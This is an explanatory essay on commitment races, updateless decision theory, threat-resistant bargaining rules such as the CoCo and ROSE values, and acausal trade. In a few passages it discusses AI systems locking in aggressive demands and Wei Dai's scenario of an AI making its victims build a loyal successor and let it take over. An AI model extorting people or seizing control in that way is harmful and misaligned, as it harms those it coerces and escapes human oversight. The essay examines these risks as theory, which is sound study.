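The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar clash in 1984. Two people share a desert island. One has turned himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The victim ends his slavery by turning himself into someone who always ignores threats. But one day the first man forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the victim brings him a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, the first man carries it out, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to acquire his disposition but irrational to act on it once he had been threatened.

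### A trade-off between learning and firmness

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no general rule lets an agent both learn about its opponent and stay firm whenever firmness would benefit it. The more an agent's choice depends on what it learns, the better it can respond to an opponent that refuses to concede, but the more other opponents can gain by refusing too.

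Chicken shows how the right balance depends on the prior. Suppose an agent expects a share *p* of its opponents to predict its policy and choose the best reply, and expects the rest to dare no matter what it does. If it always dares, it averages 3*p*. If it swerves whenever its opponent dares, opponents of both kinds will dare, and it gets 1. Always daring is better if *p* is above one third.

An agent that starts with *p* = 0.3 will therefore respond to its opponent, while one that starts with *p* = 0.4 will ignore it. Two agents that both start with 0.4 will crash. Each thinks the other is more likely than not to dare regardless, but dares anyway because 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 is more than 1.

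Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent is still relying on its prior.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it can always respond to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but his concern was whether its actions should depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide that in advance using its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

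Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. As a Go program improves, it beats people more easily, but it doesn't get any better at beating a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, since more capable agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to get a little more than their share. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) will coordinate easily and stay out of commitment races, though he finds this more plausible for agents that are in contact.

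It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Firm agents take risks that benefit them only if enough opponents give in. Agents that always respond to their opponents avoid crashes, but they may lose most of their resources to exploitation.

### Not updating on mathematical facts

An agent can learn about an opponent without observing it. If the opponent is a program whose code the agent knows, the program's choice is a mathematical fact that the agent might be able to calculate. An agent that ignores its observations but acts on its calculations can therefore still give in. If it calculates that the opponent will dare, it may swerve, and an opponent that foresees this will dare.

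A logically updateless agent also refuses to update on mathematical facts. Soto explains this with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a digit of pi. With the amounts from the original puzzle, Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Before calculating the digit, the agent considers odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

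If the digit is odd, an agent that updates on calculations refuses to pay, because it now knows the digit can't be even. A logically updateless agent pays anyway, because it judges its policy by the beliefs it held before the calculation.

This protects the agent's bargaining power against its own reasoning, but the agent has to rely on a prior from before it worked out a lot of mathematics, perhaps including much of game theory. Its early opinions about other agents may be strange. And if it thinks further thought could weaken its position, it may commit after only a few seconds of thinking.

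A commenter under Soto's post suggested that an agent should update on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent still pays Omega after an ordinary coin toss, but never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose some money if Omega used digits of pi instead of a coin, and the commenter accepted that loss.

Soto doubts that the distinction between observation and calculation is sharp enough, and thinks other agents might not respect it. If everyone acted on the results of their calculations, an agent could safely do the same. But an agent that expects others to do so may see a chance to exploit them by committing before calculating anything. Whether it takes that chance depends, again, on its prior.

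### The same theory but a different procedure

Two agents that were certain to make the same choice in Chicken would both swerve, because each would get a payoff of 2 if both swerved and 0 if both dared.

The agents don't have to be certain that their decisions are linked. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *c* that the other's decision is linked to its own and will match it, and that an unlinked opponent would swerve with probability 0.6. Daring is then worth 1.8 × (1 − *c*), and swerving is worth 2*c* + 1.6 × (1 − *c*). Swerving is better if *c* is above about 9 per cent. If an unlinked opponent would swerve with probability 0.9, *c* must be above about 29 per cent. An updateless agent that takes such links into account could therefore avoid many crashes that would happen if it ignored them.

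DiGiovanni doubts that the links will generally be strong enough, since agents that share a decision theory may still apply it by different procedures. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that, for many problems, very capable agents will end up with the same procedure because it works best, but in bargaining the best procedure depends on the other agents one is likely to meet.

Suppose one AI system has dealt mostly with agents that give in, and another mostly with agents that don't. The first may learn to stand firm and the second to look for a compromise. Each may have learned the best procedure for the opponents it met, so more practice wouldn't necessarily make their procedures more similar.

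An agent may also want to break the link between its decision and its opponent's. If it expects the opponent to swerve with probability 0.9 whatever it does, daring has an expected payoff of 2.7. If their decisions are certain to match, the most it can get is 2. An agent that is confident its opponent will swerve therefore has a reason to decide by a method the opponent doesn't use. If both agents do this, the link no longer prevents a crash.

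A commenter objected that competition would remove this problem, because CDT agents would either bind themselves to behave like agents with logical decision theories or end up with fewer resources than those agents. DiGiovanni replied that an agent gains by binding itself to a policy if others observe the policy and respond helpfully, but that binding itself to make a fair demand doesn't bring the same benefit if others choose their own demands before they can see it.

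He also questions whether updateless agents will be common. Updating works well in most situations, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit to ignore information when bargaining. Even if it did, other agents might not believe it had.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones. But he doesn't think we can be confident that AI systems with unfamiliar values will always see conflict as too damaging to risk.

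### Revising a prior that left something out

An agent may make a bad commitment because it settles on a policy before an important possibility has occurred to it. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an approach of the same name that tries to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) considers a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns repeatedly with the same coin toss. If Omega offers the original terms each time, each payment still has an expected value of $4,950 under a prior that puts heads and tails at 50 per cent. An ordinary updateless agent doesn't learn from the result, in the sense that it keeps paying even though it knows the coin fell tails. After a hundred visits it has lost $10,000.

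*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes how an agent should respond when it thinks of a new possibility. Its example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that moves first. Alice loses 1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, 10 if they crash, and nothing if the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will dare. If Alice considers only normal predictors, she seems to lose nothing by adopting a policy of always daring.

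But some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever her policy is. If Alice had thought of them at the start and given them probability *p*, she would have expected to lose 10*p* by always daring and 1 by swerving whenever the predictor dared, so she would have chosen to swerve if *p* was above 0.1. Suppose instead that she thinks of crazy predictors only after she has seen the predictor dare.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its old policy and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start if it had thought of them. If Alice's answer is 0.5, she would have lost 5 on average by always daring, so she swerves. If her answer is 0.05, she would have lost only 0.5, so she dares even now. Either way, she adds the missing possibility to her prior and judges her policies from that prior, without treating the predictor's daring as evidence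 that it is crazy.

Open-mindedness can repair a commitment that an agent made because it overlooked something. In the earlier division of 10 units, if A had never heard of the Nash solution, it could reconsider what counts as bullying when it meets B. DiGiovanni accepts that open-mindedness helps in such cases. But if A considered both rules at the start and chose the one it still prefers, it has nothing to revise. The two agents with priors of 0.6 also have nothing to revise, since each knew all along that the other might dare.

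Open-mindedness also makes an agent easier to exploit. A normal predictor could dare so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She would then lose 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior. They prefer an agent that follows that policy and sometimes gets exploited. They leave open when such an agent would rather become closed-minded. In a commitment race, it might do so if others could predict a fixed policy more easily, because that would make its commitment more effective.

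### Why defenders expect capable agents to avoid the race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that appears committed. He proposes making early commitment unprofitable, as in his rule for unfair offers. In the Chicken game above, an agent that considers 2 a fair payoff could swerve with a probability just under two thirds against a committed opponent. The opponent would then expect slightly less than 2 from daring, so it would have no reason to commit to it.

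Kokotajlo agreed in later comments that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such situations well, but he wasn't confident that people would build agents like that. Developers might give a system one of the standard decision theories, or the system might pick one up early because it works well when there are no other agents. By the time the system could replace this theory, it might already be in a race.

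Wei Dai was more doubtful. He said he had been thinking about the problem since 2009 without much progress and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem. He had only meant to describe properties a solution would need.

Kokotajlo nonetheless expects AI systems to get along better than people do. He suggests that an agent could learn to recognize exploitation and refuse it, even without a simple theory of when to refuse. It could put off thinking about hostile opponents until it understood bargaining better. It could also learn from the history of human societies with different ideas of fairness.

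Dai replied that systems that learn from people may be no better than people at resisting threats. The consequences could also be worse. Human exploiters need to keep their victims alive and working, and have to worry about rebellion. An AI system could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build another system loyal to it and let that system take over.

Another defence is that updateless agents cannot race at all. According to one commenter, an agent that calculates its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do, so neither agent decides first. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result of its calculation in advance. While still thinking, an agent can believe that its choice will affect what the other concludes, and that belief can lead it to stop thinking early and commit.

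Updateless agents might also choose together. A commenter who defended updatelessness suggested that they would use a common standard to score joint policies, which specify what both agents do. In Chicken, if they maximize the lower of the two payoffs, both swerve. If they maximize the total, three policies tie, because the payoffs add up to 4 whether both agents swerve or only one does.

The commenter recognized that this works only if the agents agree on how to resolve conflicts of interest. When A and B divided their 10 units, maximizing the product of their gains gave an even split, while giving each the same fraction of its best possible gain favoured A. A and B could disagree about which rule to use for the same reasons they disagreed about the split. Choosing a joint policy would help them carry out a standard only if they already shared one.

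### Two demands for 60 per cent

Agents can make incompatible commitments even when they are in contact and aren't updateless. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk gave the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Verifying what the other system has done takes time, so each may lock in its demand before it learns that the other has done the same, and together they demand 120 per cent.

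Suppose that two flexible systems would split the resource evenly, but a flexible system would accept 40 per cent from one that had locked in its demand. If both lock in their demands, they fight and get nothing. A system should then lock in its demand only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will stay flexible. If a fight would still leave each side with 30 per cent, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Systems are therefore less willing to risk a more destructive fight, but they will still risk one if they are confident enough that the other will stay flexible.

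Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if it found that the other had made an incompatible one. The Center points out that this may not help, because a system might fear that others will see the promise and exploit it by making high demands, and so prefer a commitment it can't take back. Its research agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which would limit the damage from incompatible demands.

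*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each agent commit to the share of a pie it will take and to a limited punishment if the demands overlap, so that a small overlap doesn't cause a disaster. It argued that agents have plenty of time to think first, because neither of their two deadlines is very urgent. They have to commit before they look at each other's commitments, and before they have done so much calculation that others can no longer simulate them.

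If both agents demand 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent. Each also destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51, so both end up with 47 per cent. This extra punishment is necessary because without it an agent could demand 70 per cent in case the other asked for only 30, and lose nothing by asking for too much.

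Each side's share shrinks quickly as the overlap grows. By the same rule, each would get only 20 per cent if both demanded 60 per cent, and nothing if both demanded two thirds.

Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument that agents could resist pressure by committing before they looked. Suppose an agent makes an exception for opponents that made themselves immovable without knowing about the exception. The agent will do better against such opponents, and the exception can't have encouraged them to become immovable. But if agents make this exception, becoming immovable without thinking may be a winning strategy. The author still thinks the punishment rule might limit the damage from small overlaps.

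A proposed protocol would instead give agents time to discover that their commitments clash and withdraw them. All commitments would go through a shared registry, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, and would remain provisional for a fixed time. Before that time ran out, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. An agent could make its decision depend on another's only if its own commitment became final after the other's.

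Suppose the provisional period is one minute. One second into a game of Chicken, Alice commits to daring. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Before the minute is over, Bob submits a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers, and Alice submits a decision to keep hers. When the registry applies these decisions, Alice dares and Bob swerves. With the payoffs used above, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1, instead of 0 each.

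The decisions must stay secret until the provisional period ends, because otherwise the agents would race to reveal that they wouldn't withdraw. The protocol discourages early disclosure by letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment.

An additional rule lets the agents negotiate during the delay. In the proposal's example, Alice gains 10 by daring, while Bob loses 20 by swerving into some bushes. Bob offers that if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly declare her the braver driver, and pay her 1. She then gains 11 and he loses only 1. To make this possible, the rule lets Alice withdraw her commitment on the condition that Bob's later one becomes final.

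Under the protocol, the first agent to register still has the advantage, so the agents still race. The protocol makes losing the race less harmful, provided that the second agent withdraws. Bob could still keep his commitment in the hope that Alice would be too frightened to keep hers, or to gain a reputation for never backing down. Alice might also make her decision credible before the period ended by having a trusted intermediary submit it.

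Everyone would also have to make their commitments through the registry, which the proposal's author considers the hardest part. An agent that can bind itself by rewriting its own code doesn't need a registry. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the decision to follow UDT as a commitment in itself, and an agent could make that decision before it had anyone to bargain with.

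## Rules for dividing gains that give threats less weight

Alice and Bob wouldn't need a registry if they already agreed on a rule for dividing what they could gain together. But a shared rule doesn't necessarily make extortion unprofitable. Under some of the best-known rules in economics, the agent with more power to harm the other can get more even when the two cooperate perfectly.

### Nash's solution and the disagreement point

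Suppose Alice and Bob can carry out a joint project. Each gets 5 if both do their share, and both get nothing if either stays out. They can also pay each other, and a unit of payment is worth the same to both.

One way to divide the total is the Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950 and which appears in Kokotajlo's example. It chooses the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets without an agreement. If the total is 10, disagreement leaves both with 0, and Alice's share is *a*, the product is *a* × (10 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 5.

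Nash's solution is the only one that meets four conditions. The parties leave no gains unused, and parties in identical positions get the same. Rescaling one party's utility doesn't change which outcome is chosen, and neither does removing an outcome the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway. None of these conditions concerns how the disagreement point came about.

Now suppose Alice has a button that destroys 4 units of Bob's payoff without reducing her own. If both expect her to press it when talks fail, the disagreement point is 0 for her and −4 for him. The product becomes *a* × (14 − *a*), so Alice gets 7 and Bob gets 3.

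Nash dealt with the choice of threats in a second paper, in 1953. Each player first names what it will do if talks fail, and the bargaining solution then starts from the outcome those threats would produce. Each player therefore chooses its threat for the effect on the final division. Other theorists proposed rival procedures, but *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) points out that all of them give the same division when two players can pay each other in money.

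### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai call this common answer the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. To calculate it, we first find the largest total *T* that the two players can produce together. We then imagine a contest in which Alice tries to make her payoff minus Bob's as large as possible, and Bob tries to make it as small as possible. One side's gain in this contest is the other's loss, so it has a definite value *D* to Alice when both play well. The CoCo value gives

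Alice: *T*/2 + *D*/2  Bob: *T*/2 − *D*/2.

Without the button, Alice and Bob always get the same payoff from the project, so *D* is 0 and each gets 5. With the button, Alice can finish 4 ahead whatever Bob does, so *D* is 4. She then gets 7 and he gets 3. They carry out the project and Bob pays Alice 2, without ever playing the contest or pressing the button.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 in total. Both vendors also choose the beach in the contest, where the first finishes $200 ahead, so the CoCo value gives the first vendor $440 and the second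 $240.

This isn't extortion, since each vendor falls back on what it would have done anyway. But the formula treats the first vendor's higher profits the same way as Alice's button.

In *Unifying Bargaining*, a 2022 series on LessWrong, the pseudonymous author Diffractor presents the CoCo value as the natural answer for games with payments and then tries to replace it. The third post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the CoCo value awards a player an extra $500 for inventing an action that it doesn't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. If Alice's button destroyed 40 units instead of 4, she would get 25 and Bob would get −15, leaving him worse off than if they had never met.

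Some economists want a value to reflect threats. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives an axiomatic foundation for such a value with any number of players. It is meant to measure what each player's position is worth, including the player's ability to threaten the others. That is reasonable to measure, but Diffractor objects that using the measurement to divide gains gives everyone a reason to invent worse threats.

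### The axiom that rewards threats

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai prove that, when both players know all the payoffs, only the CoCo value satisfies five axioms:

- The players achieve the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same amount to its share.
- A player who is ahead in every outcome doesn't get the smaller share.
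- Adding an action that merely duplicates a random mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- Gaining an action never reduces a player's share.

Diffractor rejects the last axiom, and we can see why by applying the proof to Alice's button. Suppose Alice's only option were to stay out of the project and press, which gives her 0 and Bob −4. If Bob then gets a new option that gives her 7 and him 3, Alice is 4 ahead of Bob in every outcome. The largest total is 10, so the first three axioms give her at least 7.

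Next, we give Alice back her other actions. By the last axiom, this can't lower her share. Then we remove Bob's new option. This can't raise his share, and the largest total is still 10, so Alice still gets at least 7. The same argument from Bob's side gives him at least 3.

The step that gives Alice back her other actions is doubtful. Bob might well pay someone who was bound to harm him through no choice of her own, but it doesn't follow that he should pay Alice when she can choose not to press the button.

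Diffractor first suggested choosing a different disagreement point. Each player's fallback should be whatever is best for itself given what the other does, and the players should split any gain over that outcome equally. A player would then have no reason to choose a fallback that harms the other just to get a better deal. In the project, however, Alice loses nothing by pressing, so pressing and not pressing are equally good for her once talks have failed. Most games have many fallbacks that meet Diffractor's condition, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose between them.

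### How the ROSE value works

The fourth post replaces the contest with a calculation that Diffractor calls the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". In this calculation, an imaginary coin toss decides which player has the initiative.

If Alice has it, she fixes her action first and assumes that Bob will respond with whatever is best for him. She then offers him barely more than that to do what is best for their joint total instead. From any given action, she can therefore extract the largest total Bob could produce in response, minus the most he could get for himself. Call the highest amount she can extract *X*A. Bob then proposes that they switch to the best joint plan, guarantees her *X*A and keeps the rest. If Bob has the initiative, he gets *X*B by the same method and she keeps the rest. The average of the two cases is

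Alice: ½(*T* + *X*A − *X*B)  Bob: ½(*T* + *X*B − *X*A).

The table works out *X*A for the project.

| Alice's action | Largest total Bob can produce | Most Bob can get for himself | Alice can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does her share | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Does her share and presses | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out and presses | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Pressing the button lowers the first two figures by 4 each, so it doesn't change what Alice can extract. Bob can also extract 5 when he has the initiative. The ROSE value therefore gives each of them 5, with or without the button.

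The formula depends on the assumption that the second player simply does what is best for itself. Without it, Bob could announce in advance that he will punish every action except his favourite, Alice could announce that she will ignore such announcements, and so on without end. Diffractor stops at the first step because it is the only one at which neither player is trying to extort the other. This stopping point is a stipulation, and a real agent might go further.

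Dropping the axiom about extra actions also has a drawback, because a player can then gain by having fewer actions. In the earlier game of Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3, and if both go straight, they get nothing. If payments are possible, both rules give each driver 2. Now suppose Alice's car has no steering wheel, so she can only go straight. The CoCo value still gives each driver 2. Under ROSE, Alice can extract 4 − 1 = 3 and Bob can extract 4 − 3 = 1, so she gets 3 and he gets 1.

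That seems right if the car came without a wheel. But the formula uses only the actions Alice has now, so she also gets 3 if she threw the wheel out herself. The ROSE value can therefore reward giving up options, which is how a commitment race starts. The CoCo value never does this, though it does reward building weapons. Agents that adopted ROSE would have to apply it to the game as it stood before anyone began to commit, and agree on when that was.

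### What the theorem about destruction covers

Diffractor proves that the ROSE value stays the same if every player receives buttons that destroy other players' payoffs. The buttons can have any finite strength, and one player's can be far stronger than another's. But pressing a button must not change the presser's own payoff, players must be able to combine it with any other action, and the damage must not depend on what the victim does. The value also changes smoothly with the payoffs, so if Alice slightly enjoyed pressing her button, she would gain only slightly from having it.

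The theorem doesn't cover conditional threats, which are the more familiar kind. Suppose Bob can also take over part of Alice's work, which would give her 8 and him 1. This option makes no difference by itself, because the total is only 9. But suppose Alice can set her button to go off unless he takes it. If she does her share with the button set, Bob gets 5 − 4 = 1 by doing his ordinary share, −4 by staying out and 1 by taking over her work. He can get at most 1 and can produce a total of 9, so Alice can extract 9 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. The ROSE value gives her ½(10 + 8 − 5) = 6.5.

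| Alice's button | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Destroys 4 whatever Bob does | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Destroys 40 whatever Bob does | 25, −15 | 5, 5 |
| Destroys 4 unless Bob takes over her work | 7, 3 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| Destroys 40 unless Bob takes over her work | 8.5, 1.5 | 6.5, 3.5 |

Conditional threats therefore still benefit the person making them under ROSE, as Diffractor acknowledges. But Alice gains no more from threatening to destroy 40 than from threatening to destroy 4, because Bob can always get 1 by giving in. The amount she can extract depends on how much she gains when he gives in. If Bob had a matching button and Alice could take over part of his work, both could extract 8 and they would each get 5 again.

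It isn't obvious that a rule should ignore every conditional threat. One commenter imagines that a thief could steal the gold in his house, but that he could defend it. His readiness to fight is a conditional threat, since it hurts the thief only if the thief comes for the gold, yet a rule that ignored it would favour the thief. Another commenter notes that conditional threats are hard to tell apart from conditional rewards. If Bob pays Alice only when she does what he wants, her other actions become worse for her by comparison, just as they would if he punished them. The formula would need a baseline to separate threats from rewards, and it doesn't contain one.

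### The baker, the bomb and other limits

A different comment describes a baker, Bob, who has made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Suppose the bread is worth $10 to her. The CoCo value splits the $10 equally, because Bob could throw the bread away and leave her with nothing. The ROSE value gives her almost all of it, so Bob sells the bread for a cent. If Alice has the initiative, she has to offer only a cent, because Bob would get nothing by throwing the bread away. If Bob has the initiative, he can extract nothing, because Alice benefits from the bread without having to do anything in return.

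The commenter suggests that Bob should phone before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice will agree to pay $1.01. If she has a 50 per cent chance of wanting bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. Bob then covers his costs on average but still makes hardly any profit. In this example, a rule that gives little weight to the power to withhold also gives little weight to ordinary bargaining by sellers.

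Diffractor first tried to extend the rule to groups of three or more by treating every possible coalition as a single player and averaging what each member adds to the coalitions it might join. This fails in an example where a house contains a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb counts as a player that loses 1 by not exploding. This rule gives it slightly more than −1, but it could get 0 by exploding, so it explodes and everyone else gets nothing. The final version puts all the players in a random order of initiative, and Diffractor proves that everyone gets at least what they could secure alone.

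When players can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions. If they are dividing exactly 10 units, though, the only solution gives each player 5. This doesn't change if Bob would also lose 4 if talks broke down, whereas Nash's solution would cut his share to 3. Under ROSE, the disagreement point matters only where it limits how much the other side can demand. Diffractor derives from this the rule of thumb that a settlement should be at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin and giving the winner its favourite outcome among those the loser would accept rather than walk away.

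When there are several solutions, Diffractor proposed that the players bargain again over which to use. A commenter objected that one obstinate player could threaten to ruin everything unless it got its favourite. Diffractor replied that each successful round would improve what both players get if the next round fails, so less and less would be at stake, but hadn't proved this. Diffractor also hadn't proved that a ROSE solution exists in every game without payments.

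In a later comment, Diffractor claimed to have a candidate that dealt with conditional threats and resisted threats far better than ROSE, though it felt "unpleasantly hacky". Diffractor then edited the comment to say that this candidate had failed, and that a second one provably avoids the problem but still needs a lot of work. Neither candidate appears to have been published, so the claim about the second is hard to assess.

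### Why would a strong threatener agree?

Alice gets 7 under the CoCo value and 5 under ROSE, so she needs a reason to accept ROSE. Kalai and Kalai recognize that players need such a reason. They write for arbitrators whom players can refuse, and ask whether players would still choose one who applied the CoCo value. Alice has little reason to object to the CoCo value, because her share already reflects the best threat she could make.

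Suppose Bob announces that he will follow ROSE and offers her 5. She can demand 7 instead and press the button if he refuses. If his refusal leaves her with nothing, the demand is worthwhile when she thinks he is more than 5/7 (about 71 per cent) likely to give in. With the button that destroys 40, she could demand 25, and he would need to be only more than 20 per cent likely to give in. The agents who can do the most harm therefore have the least reason to accept the rule.

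Bob could try to enforce ROSE by refusing with a calculated probability, as in Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers. To keep Alice's expected gain below 5, he would accept the demand for 7 slightly less than 5/7 of the time, and would average about 1. He would have to refuse the demand for 25 four times out of five. He would then lose 35 on average, compared with 15 if he always gave in, so refusing this often is worthwhile only if it deters her. A commenter on Samin's post *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them* also doubts that combining the rule with updatelessness would prevent threats.

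Updateless choice may strengthen Alice's position. Diffractor argued that Bob shouldn't take a threat seriously if Alice would drop it once talks had failed. A commenter under *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* replies that this assumes Alice reconsiders at that point. An updateless Alice can adopt a policy of pressing the button whenever talks fail, and she will keep to it. The commenter adds that a rule based on what agents would actually prefer to do after talks fail gives them a reason to change their preferences beforehand; for example, Alice could make herself enjoy pressing the button.

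The same commenter suggests basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks fail, so that both sides can see they gain by agreeing. But if Alice presses the button after every failure, the disagreement point is again 0 for her and −4 for Bob, and splitting the gain equally gives Alice 7 and Bob 3. Agents that always reach agreement would also never observe what happens when talks fail.

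A better reason to adopt ROSE is that agents can avoid wasting resources on the power to harm each other. Suppose that neither agent has a button yet and that each can buy one for 1 unit. Under the CoCo value, each agent does better by buying, whatever the other does. If the other hasn't bought a button, buying one yields 7 − 1 = 6 instead of 5. If the other has, it yields 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 3. So both buy, their threats cancel out, and each ends up with 4. Under ROSE, neither gains from a button of this kind, so both keep 5. CDT agents that could make a binding agreement beforehand would also have this reason to adopt ROSE. Updateless agents might adopt it without an agreement, if their choices were linked or they could verify each other's policies.

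This reason is weaker for an agent that already has a button, or that gets one as a by-product of something else it can do. The earlier argument from a prior that makes either role equally likely doesn't help much here, because the agent expects (7 + 3)/2 = 5 from the CoCo value and also 5 from ROSE. It has grounds to prefer ROSE only if threats are sometimes carried out. If a tenth of deals failed under the CoCo value and the stronger agent then pressed its button, the average would drop to 4.3.

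Another commenter on the third post proposes bargaining across many situations at once instead of within each one. Norms or institutions spanning all of them would act somewhat like an updateless agent, and a party could accept a worse deal where it is strong in return for a better one where it is weak. As before, this doesn't appeal to a party that expects to be the stronger one most of the time. If it held the only button in 80 per cent of its encounters and the other party held it in the rest, it would average 6.2 under the CoCo value, and still 5.5 if a tenth of its deals failed.

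## Agents that can never meet or communicate

Two civilizations may be so far apart that light from one never reaches the other, so neither can make an offer, issue a threat or find out what the other did. Some decision theorists think such agents could still bargain. If so, they might also be able to extort one another.

### How acausal trade works

Acausal trade is acausal bargaining that leads to an exchange. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the example of a civilization A that values animal welfare and a civilization B that values beautiful paperclips. A makes some paperclips, and B gives some animals happy lives. Neither ever sees what it gets in return. Each must therefore care about what happens outside its own region, since otherwise happy animals in B's region would be worth nothing to A.

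Suppose each side can make a contribution that lowers its own payoff by 1 unit and raises the other's by 3. If both contribute, each gains 2.

A works out what kinds of civilizations probably exist and what they want, and concludes that some are like B. It then models how B decides, and finds that B will contribute only if B's model of A shows A contributing. B reasons about A in the same way. Each therefore has reason to think their decisions will match. The choice is then between both contributing and neither contributing, so both contribute.

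It can be worth contributing even if A isn't certain that B's choice will match its own. Suppose A thinks B will contribute with probability *p* if A does and with probability *q* if A doesn't. Contributing is worth 3*p* − 1 to A and keeping its resources is worth 3*q*, so A should contribute if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one third. A CDT agent sets *p* equal to *q*, so it never contributes. An agent that takes the link between the two choices into account will also keep its resources if it expects B to contribute regardless.

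### Simulation, proof and correlation

A could try to predict B by simulating it. But B's decision depends on what A does, so the simulated B would have to simulate A, which would simulate B, without end. Each agent could prevent this by contributing without simulating 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise copying what its simulated partner does. The chain would then stop after 20 levels on average, and both would contribute. A would still have to know how B decides in enough detail to simulate it.

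Critch expects civilizations to use proofs instead, because a proof can refer to itself without running forever. One of his tools is Payor's lemma, a short theorem in the logic of provability. Suppose A and B each contribute if they can prove the statement "if it is provable that we both contribute, then we both contribute." This rule has a definite outcome even though it sounds circular.

1. Imagine that a proof existed that both contribute. Anyone who had it could also prove the weaker claim "if such a proof exists, both contribute", because the proof already establishes the second half.
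2. A proof of the weaker claim is exactly what the rule requires, so both would contribute.
3. The first two steps therefore prove that a proof of joint contribution would lead both to contribute.
4. This meets the condition in the rule, so both contribute.

Let *x* stand for "both contribute" and ☐*x* for "*x* is provable". If ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then so is *x*.

The programs in a program equilibrium can read each other's code, but A and B have to know each other's rules without reading them. A review posted under *Acausal normalcy* agrees that abstract reasoning is more practical than literal simulation but doubts that proofs of this kind are the right model. Searching for proofs is too slow in general, and nobody knows how to extend the argument far beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma.

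The lemma also works for any *x*. If *x* is "the target pays and the threatener does no harm", and both agents follow the rule for that *x*, the target pays. Proofs can help agents carry out an agreement they have chosen, but the agents still have to choose a fair one.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on correlation instead. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) explains the idea with two copies of a program in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither copy can affect the other, but each one's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose. A large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as people do but want different things. Someone who decides to promote those agents' values as well as her own gets evidence that they are making the same decision, without having to model any particular one of them.

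Suppose each of these agents has 1 unit of resources. Half of them have one set of values and half have another, and each set benefits by the square root of the resources an agent spends on it. If all agents spend everything on their own values, each set gains an average of 0.5 per agent. If they all split their resources evenly between the two sets, each set gains about 0.71 per agent, which is 41 per cent more.

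The gain shrinks if agents think most others share their values, which is a natural belief for an agent that treats its own values as evidence about everyone else's. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to agents who all hold such a belief. In the last column, benefits grow with the logarithm of resources, and each agent has a billion units.

| Share of others that each agent thinks have its own values | Gain with square-root benefits | Gain with logarithmic benefits |
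|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

### What happens without an agreement?

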